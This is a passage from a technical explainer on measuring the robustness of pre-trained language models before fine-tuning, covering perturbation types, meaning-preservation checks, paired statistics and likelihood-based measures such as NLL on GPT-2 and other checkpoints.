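# Measuring the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models Before Fine-tuning

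## What robustness means for a model that has no task yet

A pre-trained language model, or base model, is a neural network that has been trained on a large body of general text to predict missing or next words but has not yet been adapted to a particular use. In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change. Engineers usually measure the robustness of a finished application by its accuracy. For example, they add typing errors to the messages that reach a spam filter and count how many it still sorts correctly. A base model has no task on which to measure accuracy, so researchers measure how much other quantities change when the text changes slightly, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words, its answers to prompts, or the vectors it computes internally.

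### From a sentence to a prediction

In pre-training, a program hides some words of a text or cuts the text off, and the model assigns a probability to every possible missing word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the original words more probable. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint.

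BERT, a small model that Google published in 2018, is a convenient example. Its tokenizer splits the sentence "The film was delightful." into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. If the vocabulary holds each word whole, the tokens are *the*, *film*, *was*, *delightful* and the full stop. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and another at the end, for a total of seven tokens. The base version of BERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and recomputes all seven vectors in twelve successive layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so the final vector for *film* also depends on *delightful*. These vectors are the model's representations. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), a method for making sentence vectors steadier, averages the token vectors from the last layer to get one vector for the whole sentence.

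The 768 numbers are not yet a prediction for any task. A developer who wants to sort film reviews adds a classification head, which in the simplest case is a matrix with one row of 768 weights for "favourable" and one for "unfavourable". Multiplying the matrix by the sentence vector gives two scores. For example, scores of 2 and −1 correspond to a probability of about 95% for "favourable". Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the full model as $f(x) = W g(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $g$ is the function that turns it into a representation, and $W$ is the head. Their experiments are on image models, but the notation also applies to text models.

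The developer can now train $W$ alone and leave $g$ unchanged, in which case the base model is called frozen. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training every weight. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) does this with a linear head on the final layer. Adaptation is the broader term for any way of fitting a base model to a use.

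If one word is misspelled, as in "The film was delihgtful," the tokenizer will probably break the unfamiliar string into several fragments. The model then starts from a different and longer list of tokens, and every vector shifts, including those of the unchanged words. A researcher can immediately measure how far $g(x)$ shifts, without reviews, labels or $W$.

### A relation with four places

To call a model robust, without more, leaves out most of the information. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, the thing that somebody changes; a domain, which limits the changes; and a tolerance, the largest movement of the target that still counts as stable. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ when, for every setting $m$ in the domain $D_M$,

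$$d_T(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $d_T$ measures distance, $do(M=m)$ means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance.

For a base model the modifier is usually the text, and the domain is a set of perturbations $B(x)$: the controlled changes that the assessor allows for the text $x$. The target is the hard part. Freiesleben and Grote treat performance in deployment as the most important one, and a model without a task has none, so whoever measures must pick a substitute. Substitutes can disagree. Two perturbations may do similar damage to the generated text while they disrupt different representations inside the model, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out. A usable statement fills all four places, for example: when a program replaces one content word in ten with a synonym, the cosine similarity between the old and the new sentence vector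 of this checkpoint stays above 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way.)

The words "for every" make the definition strict, and many measurements relax it to an average:

$$\text{average shift} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B(x)}\; d(g(x), g(x'))$$

$$\text{worst-case shift} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} d(g(x), g(x'))$$

Both formulas average over texts, but they treat the perturbations of a single text differently and can give very different results. Suppose a classifier gets 100 sentences right, each sentence has ten allowed misspellings, and exactly one of the ten flips the answer. Average accuracy on the misspelled sentences is 90%. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of examples that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation, which in this case is zero. The average describes what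 happens to honest users, who make typing errors more or less at random, while robust accuracy accounts for a spammer who looks for the one misspelling that works.

Finding the worst case also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues allow a typo in each word independently, so a four-word sentence with 20 variants per word has 160,000 versions. Researchers therefore usually search for a damaging perturbation instead of trying them all. A search can miss the worst one, so accuracy against it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Across six tasks, the defence that Jones and colleagues built reached a robust accuracy of 71.3%, which they could compute exactly. A typo-corrector reached 35.3% against a simple greedy attack, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than that. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) recorded the worst result over a fixed set of transformations,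 because an adversarial search needs many adaptive queries to the model and was not feasible at that scale.

### Why stability alone is not robustness

A model that maps every text to the same vector, $g(x) = c$, has an average shift and a worst-case shift of zero under any perturbation, so it satisfies the inequality above even with the tolerance set to zero. It is also useless, because $W g(x)$ is the same for every text whatever $W$ is. Any classifier on top of it gives every text the same answer, so it gets half the cases right on a balanced two-way task. Jones and colleagues make this point about sentence encodings, and Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target.

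Published results include a model that behaves much like the constant model. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) scores models by dividing their performance on perturbed text by their performance on clean text. One of its tests is WNLI, a small dataset that tests whether a sentence containing a pronoun implies a second sentence with the pronoun filled in. The fine-tuned BERT scored a perfect 1.00 on WNLI both when the nouns were deleted and when the verbs were deleted. Its clean accuracy was 65.1%, the same as always giving the more common answer in that test set. Most likely, the model gave nearly the same answer to every input.

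Demanding too much stability can also force a model's behaviour to be the same for every input. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this happens when the behaviour must survive every step shorter than some fixed distance and such steps connect all the inputs. The proof links inputs in a chain of small steps. For example, changing one letter at a time turns *cold* into *cord*, *card*, *ward* and finally *warm*. If no one-letter change may alter the verdict, "The soup was cold" and "The soup was warm" must receive the same one. A tester can avoid this, for instance, by perturbing only genuine texts and never the perturbed ones again, or by requiring most nearby inputs to agree instead of all. Hornischer considers a fixed range too strong a requirement and a range that varies from input to input too weak, and regards a probabilistic version as a promising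 start.

So a test also needs cases where the meaning of the text changes and the output should change too. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* calls the two parts of such a test invariance and equivariance, and notes that equivariance is hard to test in general because each changed text needs a correct new answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests both in models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures the mean absolute change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the caption, and the mean drop in the score when an edit makes the caption false by changing an object, a colour or a number. A model that gives every caption the same score gets zero on both measures, which is the best possible result for paraphrases but means that it fails to detect the false captions.

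Heydari and colleagues evaluate sentence vectors by both cosine similarity and retrieval rate, the share of perturbed sentences whose closest clean sentence is their own original. With vectors that their small trained network computes from a frozen BERT, replacing half the content words with synonyms gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.916 and a retrieval rate of 98.3%. Deleting 30% of the content words gave almost the same similarity, 0.918, but a lower retrieval rate of 95.8%. A constant representation would score a similarity of 1 but retrieve only at chance, so retrieval detects total collapse. It would not detect that a model's vectors barely reflect the word *not*, because sentences about different subjects would still be easy to tell apart. Detecting that failure requires edits that target meaning.

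*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) shows how well adapted models can tolerate edits to a prompt while often failing to respond to changes in its meaning. Ismailov and Asanova gave 50 programming problems to six 2025 commercial models. After deletions that the abstract puts at 90% of the prompt, the resulting programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases. After a swap of one decisive word, such as *min* for *max*, only 54% of the programs stopped passing them. The 85% would raise an invariance score, but Ismailov and Asanova consider it a fault and attribute much of it to the function's descriptive name, from which a model can reproduce a familiar solution. The asymmetry is large enough to survive two doubts about the figures. The methods section describes deleting 10% of the *remaining* tokens at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35% of the text,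 and a program that fails the old tests has not necessarily solved the new problem.

All this assumes that someone can tell which edits keep the meaning. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two language models judged the same edits, and their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge accepted 88 to 97% of the placebo edits, and the other accepted 44 to 72%. Acceptance by both is a useful filter, but it doesn't prove that an edit keeps the meaning. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may alter the meaning at high strengths, so they claim to measure stability, not equivalence. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of stating in advance what a stable model should do under each family of perturbations, and admits a test item only after a validity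 check.

### Why measure before fine-tuning

One checkpoint can serve many applications, and repairing each separately repeats the same work. Jones and colleagues therefore argue for a component that engineers make robust once and then reuse. Often the later task is also unknown, or its owner will not share the data, but robustness can still be measured on unlabeled text.

A fault found before fine-tuning also has fewer possible causes. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) compared models with different pre-training data after fine-tuning them on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model pre-trained on English got 84.5% right, and one pre-trained on artificial strings of nested parentheses got 79.4%. On an adversarial version of the test, the English model fell to 64.8% and the parentheses model to 1.0%. This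 difference comes from pre-training, and ordinary accuracy alone would have made the two models look nearly equal. But pre-training is not always the source of the fault. When the task was to recognize duplicate questions, every model fell to about 43% on a hard test set, including one with no pre-training. All these tests were also run after fine-tuning, so they don't show that a measurement on the base model would have caught the faults that did come from pre-training.

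### Three claims, and what each one needs

People use measurements on base models to support three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- (a) this checkpoint is stable under these perturbations;
- (b) this checkpoint is more robust than that one;
- (c) models adapted from this checkpoint will be robust.

Claims (a) to (c) require progressively more evidence. Claim (a) is about an object the assessor already has. Supporting it requires a sample of relevant texts, a stated set $B(x)$, a choice between the average and the worst case, a tolerance, and a check that changes in meaning still have an effect. The claim does not cover perturbations outside $B(x)$.

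Comparing two checkpoints also requires a quantity that means the same thing for both. Distances between vectors do not always meet this requirement, because halving every number in $g(x)$ and doubling every number in $W$ halves the measured shift without changing any prediction. Ratios of perturbed to clean accuracy can make a weak model look robust. In the QNLI results above, a model whose pre-training text imitated only pairs of neighbouring words fell from 59.8% to 53.8%, a ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the English model, though its clean accuracy was not far above guessing.

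The perturbations and their code must match as well. *perturber* (2026), which offers a standard catalog of 68 perturbations, warns that small implementation differences make robustness figures from different studies hard to compare. It also cites Romanou and colleagues' finding that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases, so a ranking under one perturbation is weak support for (b). Model settings also affect the results. *Brittlebench* (2026), which separates a model's brittleness from the difficulty of the questions, treats its GPT-5 results as a lower bound because the model ran in minimal thinking mode.

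Claim (c) is a forecast about models that nobody has built yet. Adaptation changes the model that the assessor measured and can destroy its robustness. Nern and colleagues added a linear head to the frozen representation of an adversarially pre-trained image model, and it correctly classified 42.2% of the images in a ten-category set under attack. Full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell to 3.9%. Their pre-adaptation score was informative about the linear head's robustness, but they found no predictive relationship between the score and robustness after full fine-tuning.

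Adaptation can also create robustness that the base model lacked. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open language models, on text split into single characters. The base models could not continue it sensibly, but the versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers to instructions) did much better. Judging from the base models alone would therefore have underestimated how robust the fine-tuned versions were.

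Two findings give reason to expect such surprises in language models generally. Neerudu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the later layers more than the earlier ones, and many measurements take their vectors from the last layer. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen model's representations, also find rich linguistic structure in base models, yet the fine-tuned versions of those models often rely on shallow cues. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* tries to explain this conflict. To support (c), then, an assessor has to measure several checkpoints, adapt them all by the method that the application will use, test them again, and check whether the early scores predicted the later ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes evaluation that would help researchers choose a pre-trained model in this way as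 an ongoing challenge.

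## Choosing the checkpoint, the texts and the perturbations

### What "base" covers now

Developers used to go straight from pre-training on general text to adaptation. Many now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, in which training continues on a smaller, more selective mixture of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as a phase longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pre-training, with data that combine general text and specialized material such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. The resulting model is often still called "base".

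The share of instruction-like data in mid-training mixtures varies widely. *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* describes a base model from the Allen Institute for AI that was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion, of which 14% are questions and answers, 8% are "thinking" and 6% are instructions. The mixture in *Olmo 3* (2025) takes 1.1% of its tokens from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset for fine-tuning chat models. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a mid-training budget of about 40% reasoning, 30% coding and agent data, and 30% general chat. The corpus in *EngGPT2* (2026) consists of public post-training and reasoning data. The distinction between mid-training and post-training will probably blur further, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes plans to move more reasoning and chat data from post-training into mid-training.

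Mid-training can change a model more than the post-training that follows. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write how-to procedures. OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights scored 10.43 at the end of pre-training, 22.29 after mid-training and 27.36 after post-training. About 70% of the total gain came while the model still counted as a base model. Robustness may also develop early. If the fine-tuned OLMo 2 learned to handle text split into single characters from instruction examples, a mid-trained model may already have part of that ability. Comparing one model family before mid-training with another after it would then mostly reflect differences in their training data.

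Arcee AI has released both kinds of model from the same run, *Trinity Large*. One is an ordinary base model trained on 17 trillion tokens, and the other is "TrueBase", a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens. According to Arcee AI, TrueBase predates both the instruction data and the annealing, the final lowering of the learning rate. Comparing the two is useful but can't isolate the effect of the instruction data, because the later model was also annealed and trained on seven trillion more tokens.

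The right checkpoint for a forecast about adapted models is the one that developers will adapt, usually the final base model. Earlier checkpoints help identify the stage at which a weakness appeared.

### What to record, and where to find checkpoints

One model name can cover several sets of weights. The Olmo Hybrid repository, for example, holds checkpoints from three training stages under names such as "stage1-step10000", and its main revision is the final checkpoint. An assessor should therefore record the repository, revision, stage, step and number of training tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is a good example. For its main analysis, it lists the OLMo 2 repository, the 37 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, the approximate token count at the last checkpoint (76 billion) and the 16-bit number format in which the weights were loaded.

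The number format belongs in the record because developers also publish quantized builds, which store the weights with fewer bits, so testing one means testing different weights. Any merging also belongs in the record. Ai2 merged two mid-training runs of Olmo Hybrid before the last stage, and the mid-trained model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) is the equal-weight average of three variants. No training step produced those averaged weights, so the model has no exact place on a curve of robustness against training steps. The last items in the record are the tokenizer version and the cutoff date of the training data.

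Few model families have enough public checkpoints to draw such a curve. Ai2 (2026) releases training data and intermediate checkpoints with its Olmo models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 checkpoints, covering every training stage, for six models of 0.9 to 375 billion weights. The smallest model has 36 checkpoints and each of the others has 68 to 70. An earlier model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, listed the intermediate checkpoints only as forthcoming, so it is worth checking the repository itself. The European Open Source AI Index also lists base models from the Apertus and SmolLM families, but it has no category for intermediate checkpoints.

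### The perturbations

The table applies the main kinds of edit to one sentence, "The bank did not raise its rates in May."

| Edit | Result | What it tests | How it can alter the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise | The b7nk did not raise its rat%s in May. | Recognition of words whose usual tokens have broken up | It can turn *not* into *now*, or corrupt a name or number |
| Keyboard typo | The bank did not raise its rstes in May. | The same, under errors that people make | A slip from *r* to *d* turns *rates* into *dates* |
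| Random token or word substitution | The bank did not raise its orange in May. | How far one wrong item disturbs the rest | It nearly always does |
| Synonym | The bank did not lift its rates in May. | Dependence on particular words | The synonym may fit another sense, as in "rear its rates" |
| Paraphrase | In May the bank left its rates alone. | Dependence on wording and sentence structure | This one rules out a cut, which the original does not |
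| Reordering | The bank did not its raise rates in May. | Use of word order | It can change who did what to whom |
| Different tokens | The same text, with *rates* entered as *r* and *ates* | Whether the model treats different token sequences for one string alike | It cannot, because the text is identical |

Two programs can implement the same edit differently. For character noise, *How Perturbations Propagate* draws replacements from digits, letters and common punctuation, and for typos it uses only adjacent keys. The typo generator in *perturber* also transposes and doubles letters, merges words and imitates phonetic misspellings. Token substitution can insert a fragment or a symbol, whereas word substitution in *How Perturbations Propagate* uses only alphabetic tokens. For reordering, the paper shuffles only the tokens inside one continuous window. Shuffling and token substitution keep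 the number of tokens fixed, but the other text edits may change it, which matters when an assessor compares vectors position by position.

Random substitution destroys a text's meaning, so nobody expects a model to be unaffected by it. It serves as a baseline for judging the damage from other perturbations. For example, it can be the matched random control for HotFlip, a search that uses the model's gradients to find harmful tokens.

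Replacing a word with a synonym often changes the meaning of a sentence. Heydari and colleagues choose at random among the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, while *perturber* is meant to pick the right sense from the context. The catalog in *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates synonym replacement with *suspect* and *doubt*, but "I suspect that he lied" and "I doubt that he lied" are close to opposites.

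Paraphrases usually come from a language model, which can return different text when given the same prompt again, so the assessor should save the paraphrases and not just the prompt. One way to paraphrase a text is to translate it into another language and back. The paraphrase tends to differ more from the original when the two languages are more distantly related.

Changing only the tokens is the cleanest edit of all. The assessor passes the alternative token sequence straight to the model, so any change in the output comes from the segmentation. Doubled spaces and invisible zero-width characters also change the tokens, but they change the text too. (How segmentation affects answers is a matter for prompting tests.)

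### Checking that the meaning survives

Otmakhova and colleagues give the most complete procedure. They asked GPT-4o for 17 types of minimal edit, from spelling to dialect, and discarded results whose Levenshtein distance from the original was larger than expected. (Levenshtein distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.) For the classification tasks, four paid annotators then judged whether each remaining edit followed its instructions and read fluently. They kept 93% of the changes to casual style but only 50% of the edits that swapped a simple word for one with a prefix or suffix. Without this check, an assessor may be testing the model on many faulty edits.

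In a second stage, annotators labelled the edited text for the task without knowing the original label. Negation changed the label in 53% of the sentiment examples, and swapping two people's grammatical roles changed it in 82% of the examples where the task was to say whom a pronoun means. If annotators chose "Neutral" or "Not sure", the example went out. Two school mathematics problems, which the researchers checked themselves, show the difference between relabelling and rejecting:

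- A class has 12 boys and 12 girls; a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity. How many students are not? The answer is 17. If the edit says that those fractions are *not* on varsity, the answer becomes 7, so the example stays with a new label.
- A problem asks for the number of blue birds in some trees. The edit replaces one *blue* with the invented word *sprat*. Nobody can tell whether sprat birds are blue, so the example has no answer and must go.

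Without a task, there is no label to check, but annotators can instead judge whether the original and perturbed sentences imply each other. "The bank left its rates alone" implies that the bank did not raise them, but a bank that did not raise its rates may have cut them, so this test would exclude the paraphrase in the table.

A language model can do part of the screening. The test of *perturber* used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs and paired its verdict with edit distance, because a judge will call two strings equivalent if they barely differ. Formatting edits, equivalent written forms and padding scored 1.00 for sameness of meaning, and word-level edits scored 0.74. Edits that deliberately changed the content scored 0.15, which shows that the judge can distinguish them from edits that preserve meaning. All the pairs came from six input texts, so the scores illustrate the method but don't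 establish that any single edit preserves meaning. At least one verdict seems wrong: the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The published table cuts off the rest, but a *why* question is unlikely to have the same answer. People still need to check a sample of each type of edit.

### Counting changed answers

Once a test contains edits that should change the answer, a plain count of unchanged outputs no longer works. Otmakhova and colleagues solve this by scoring correctness against the label that is right for each version. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the model answers original $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be the same for the edited version. Then

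$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

is the percentage of examples on which correctness changed. A model that keeps giving the old answer after the label has changed gets $o_i = 1$ and $m_i = 0$, which counts against it. So does an accidental repair, from wrong to right, since the model's success then depended on the wording.

On the mathematics problems, negation gave an average $U$ of 12.8% over five language models, compared with 0.8% for spelling errors, so a test set of typos alone would have missed the larger weakness. Otmakhova and colleagues see the negation result as a sign of memorized solutions. Model size helped mainly with surface changes. From the 8-billion-parameter to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, $U$ fell from 10% to 2% for spelling errors but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

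Otmakhova and colleagues use "base LLMs" to mean chat models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so every model in the study had already been adapted. The procedure also applies to models that have not been adapted, but these percentages may not. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a sampling temperature of 1, so some of their answers would probably change on a second run of the *unedited* text. Running the original texts twice would show how much of $U$ is due to this noise.

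*perturber* previews results from a setting that does suit a base model. The test is ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions; the model ranks the given answers by probability, and only the question changes. Over 1,172 questions, the mean changes in accuracy were small:

| Edit | Mean change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Realistic typos | −2.30 |
| Repeated letters | −1.88 |
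| Confusable words (*of* → *off*) | −0.85 |
| Doubled spaces | −0.34 |

Small spelling changes turned some correct answers wrong. One model answered correctly that skin is flexible, but chose *brittle* when "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?" When "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" became "Which off the following...", the answer changed from wind to snow. *perturber* prints twelve such cases, all selected because a right answer turned wrong, so they show that this failure occurs but not how often.

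A better measure is the number of answers that change in either direction. Confusable words changed around fifty answers on each model, though the net effect was near zero. A loss of 0.85 points is about 10 questions out of 1,172. If fifty answers changed between right and wrong, about thirty became wrong and twenty became right by accident. $U$ would then be 50/1,172, or 4.3%, five times the net loss.

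### Strength, texts and seeds

The same edit rate means different things for different types of perturbation. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, a rate of 5% gives every character a 5% chance of replacement under character noise, and every token a 5% chance under token substitution. Character noise at this rate therefore changes about 23% of five-letter words ($1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$). Heydari and colleagues apply their rate to content words only. To compare two types fairly, the assessor should measure the share of words changed and the edit distance after the edit, and report both.

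Testing at a single strength can also rank perturbations in the wrong order. With the sentence vectors of Heydari and colleagues, masking 10% of the content words reduced cosine similarity to 0.944, while deleting them reduced it to 0.974. At 30%, similarity was 0.014 higher after masking than after deletion. Three or four strengths are enough to reveal such a reversal, if the assessor chooses them before the main run, using texts that are then set aside.

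The texts should resemble those the model will be used on, and the model should not have trained on them. If a model has memorized a passage, it predicts the clean version unusually well, and a typo may disrupt its recall without showing much about how it handles text it hasn't memorized. WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia articles used in *How Perturbations Propagate*, predates most current models, so its articles are probably in their training data. The simplest remedy is to use text written after the model's training cutoff, which for Olmo Hybrid is December 2024. Comparing two models requires text written after the later cutoff. If the training data is open, the assessor can also search it for the passages.

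Chance affects the results through both the choice of texts and the random edits. *How Perturbations Propagate* draws 300 sequences at random with a fixed seed and uses them for every model and edit, which keeps comparisons fair. Repeating the edits with different seeds then shows whether a result depends on which words were changed. Heydari and colleagues report that the mean similarity for synonyms at 50% had a standard deviation of only 0.0005 over six seeds. The sentences were the same for all six, so that figure doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other sentences.

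### Comparing each text with itself

Texts differ much more from one another than a light edit changes any of them. An assessor can remove most of that variation by subtracting each text's clean score from its own perturbed score. Suppose six texts have the following negative log-likelihoods (NLL), where a higher number means that the text surprises the model more:

| Text | Clean | Perturbed | Difference |
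|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| E | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| F | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A program draws six of the six differences with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all, and takes their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval, here 0.23 to 0.37. If the program instead resamples the clean and the perturbed columns separately, as though they came from different texts, the interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9 and includes zero. The data and the mean difference are the same in both cases. (With only six texts even the paired bootstrap interval is somewhat too narrow; a real test needs hundreds.)

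The gain depends on the correlation $r$ between clean and perturbed scores, since the variance of the differences is

$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_{\text{clean}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pert}}^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}\,\sigma_{\text{pert}}$$

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, replacing 5% of the words with synonyms raised the mean NLL of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from 3.917 to 4.212, with standard deviations of 0.383 and 0.411. With 300 texts, the interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.36 if the scores are treated as unpaired. If $r$, the correlation between the original and perturbed scores, were 0.9, the paired interval would be 0.27 to 0.32. Readers cannot calculate $r$ from the published means and standard deviations, which is a good reason to release the score of every text.

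With several edit seeds, the program should first average the differences within each text and then resample whole texts. Treating five edited versions of each of 300 texts as 1,500 independent observations makes the interval too narrow. The same method works for right and wrong answers, where each edit changes the score by −1, 0 or 1. If edits turn 30 of one model's 1,172 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about −2.0 to 0.3 percentage points, so the average effect is indistinguishable from zero even though 50 answers changed.

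## Measuring how perturbed text changes the model's likelihoods

A base model gives a probability to every token of a text, so a researcher can edit the text and measure how far those probabilities fall. The usual summary is the negative log-likelihood of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(-\ln p(x_1) - \ln p(x_2 \mid x_1) - \dots - \ln p(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})\Big)$$

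Each probability depends on all the earlier tokens. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the three terms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and the NLL is their mean, 2.30. Many papers instead report perplexity, $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$, which is 10 in this example, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens each time.

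One pass through the model gives all the terms in a text's likelihood, because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position. The assessor runs the original and perturbed versions of each text and takes the paired difference. The first token has no context, so the assessor either leaves it out or puts the same start marker before both versions.

BERT and other masked models do not predict from left to right, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The usual substitute is a pseudo-likelihood, computed by hiding one token at a time, recording the model's probability for it given the rest of the text, and averaging the negative logarithms. This takes one prediction per token. The result is not comparable with an ordinary NLL because each prediction also uses the words to the right. When the tokenizer splits a misspelling such as *delihgtful* into fragments, the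 visible fragments make the hidden one easier to guess, so the typo can look nearly harmless. Hiding the later fragments of the same word together with the target reduces this effect.

### Scoring the corrupted text, or the text after it

Take the text "The bank did not raise its rates in May. Savers were disappointed." and a typo that turns *rates* into *rstes*. The assessor can score the whole corrupted text, including the fragments of *rstes*. Alternatively, the assessor can corrupt only the first sentence and score the second, which is the same in both runs:

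$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the clean context, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one and $y$ the untouched continuation. A low probability for *rstes* is correct, since the string is rare. A worse prediction of *Savers* is closer to what people mean by fragility, and only the continuation score isolates it.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, scored untouched words in this way on an LSTM, a kind of network that preceded today's language models. When they deleted the content words from the context, starting five tokens before the target, perplexity rose by about 65%, or 0.50 nats. Deleting the same number of tokens at random raised it by only 17%, or 0.16 nats, so most of the damage came from which words were missing rather than how many. Shuffling words had almost no effect when they were more than 50 tokens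 before the target. Reports of a continuation score therefore need to include the distance between the edits and the scored tokens.

A frozen model can fail on a damaged context for two reasons: the information is gone, or it is still there in an unfamiliar form. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two by training a new model with GPT-2's architecture on each kind of damaged context, so that the damage was no longer unfamiliar. They then expressed the remaining loss as a share of what the context had contributed:

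$$\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid \tilde{x}) - \mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{NLL}(y) - \mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x)}$$

Shuffling all the words in a 512-token context removed 41% of its usable information about the next 256 tokens, while shuffling words only within groups of three removed 14%.

The ratio is still useful to someone who is assessing a finished checkpoint and can't retrain it. Suppose the continuation has an NLL of 3.2 after the clean context, 3.5 after the corrupted one and 4.0 with no context. The clean context lowers the NLL by 0.8 nats, and the corruption removes 0.3 nats of that benefit, or 38%. A ratio above 1 means that the corrupted context was worse than none. If a model is stable only because it ignores the context, the denominator will be close to zero. On a frozen model, the ratio reflects both the information lost to corruption and the model's unfamiliarity with corrupted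 text. The assessor should place the boundary between context and continuation at a sentence break, and check that the continuation has the same token sequence after the clean and corrupted contexts.

Another method needs no continuation and compares the model's whole distribution over the next token with and without the perturbation. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) does this for 18 base and chat language models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. When words were dropped at random, the models' curves almost coincided. Differences between models accounted for 0.7% of the variance across sentences, compared with 4.6% under character noise. A ranking of models by their response to dropped words would therefore rest on very small differences. Some of the divergence is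 also appropriate, because a next-word prediction ought to change when the word just before it is missing.

### Six perturbations of GPT-2

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They applied six perturbations to 300 WikiText-2 sequences of at least 128 tokens. They measured NLL and output divergence, which is the edit distance between the texts the model generates from the clean and perturbed inputs, divided by the length of the longer text. The smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.917 on clean text, and the perturbations changed it as follows.

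| Perturbation | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% | Output divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 | 0.883 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 | 0.796 |
| Random tokens | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 | 0.577 |
| Random words | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 | 0.569 |
| Synonyms | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 | 0.421 |
| Shuffled window | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 | 0.387 |

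Which perturbation does the most damage depends on the measure. At 30%, random tokens produce the highest NLL but a middling output divergence, while random characters produce the highest output divergence. Output divergence is limited because edit distance doesn't distinguish a sensible alternative continuation from a nonsensical one. The NLL column has a more serious problem, which depends on the text that the researchers scored.

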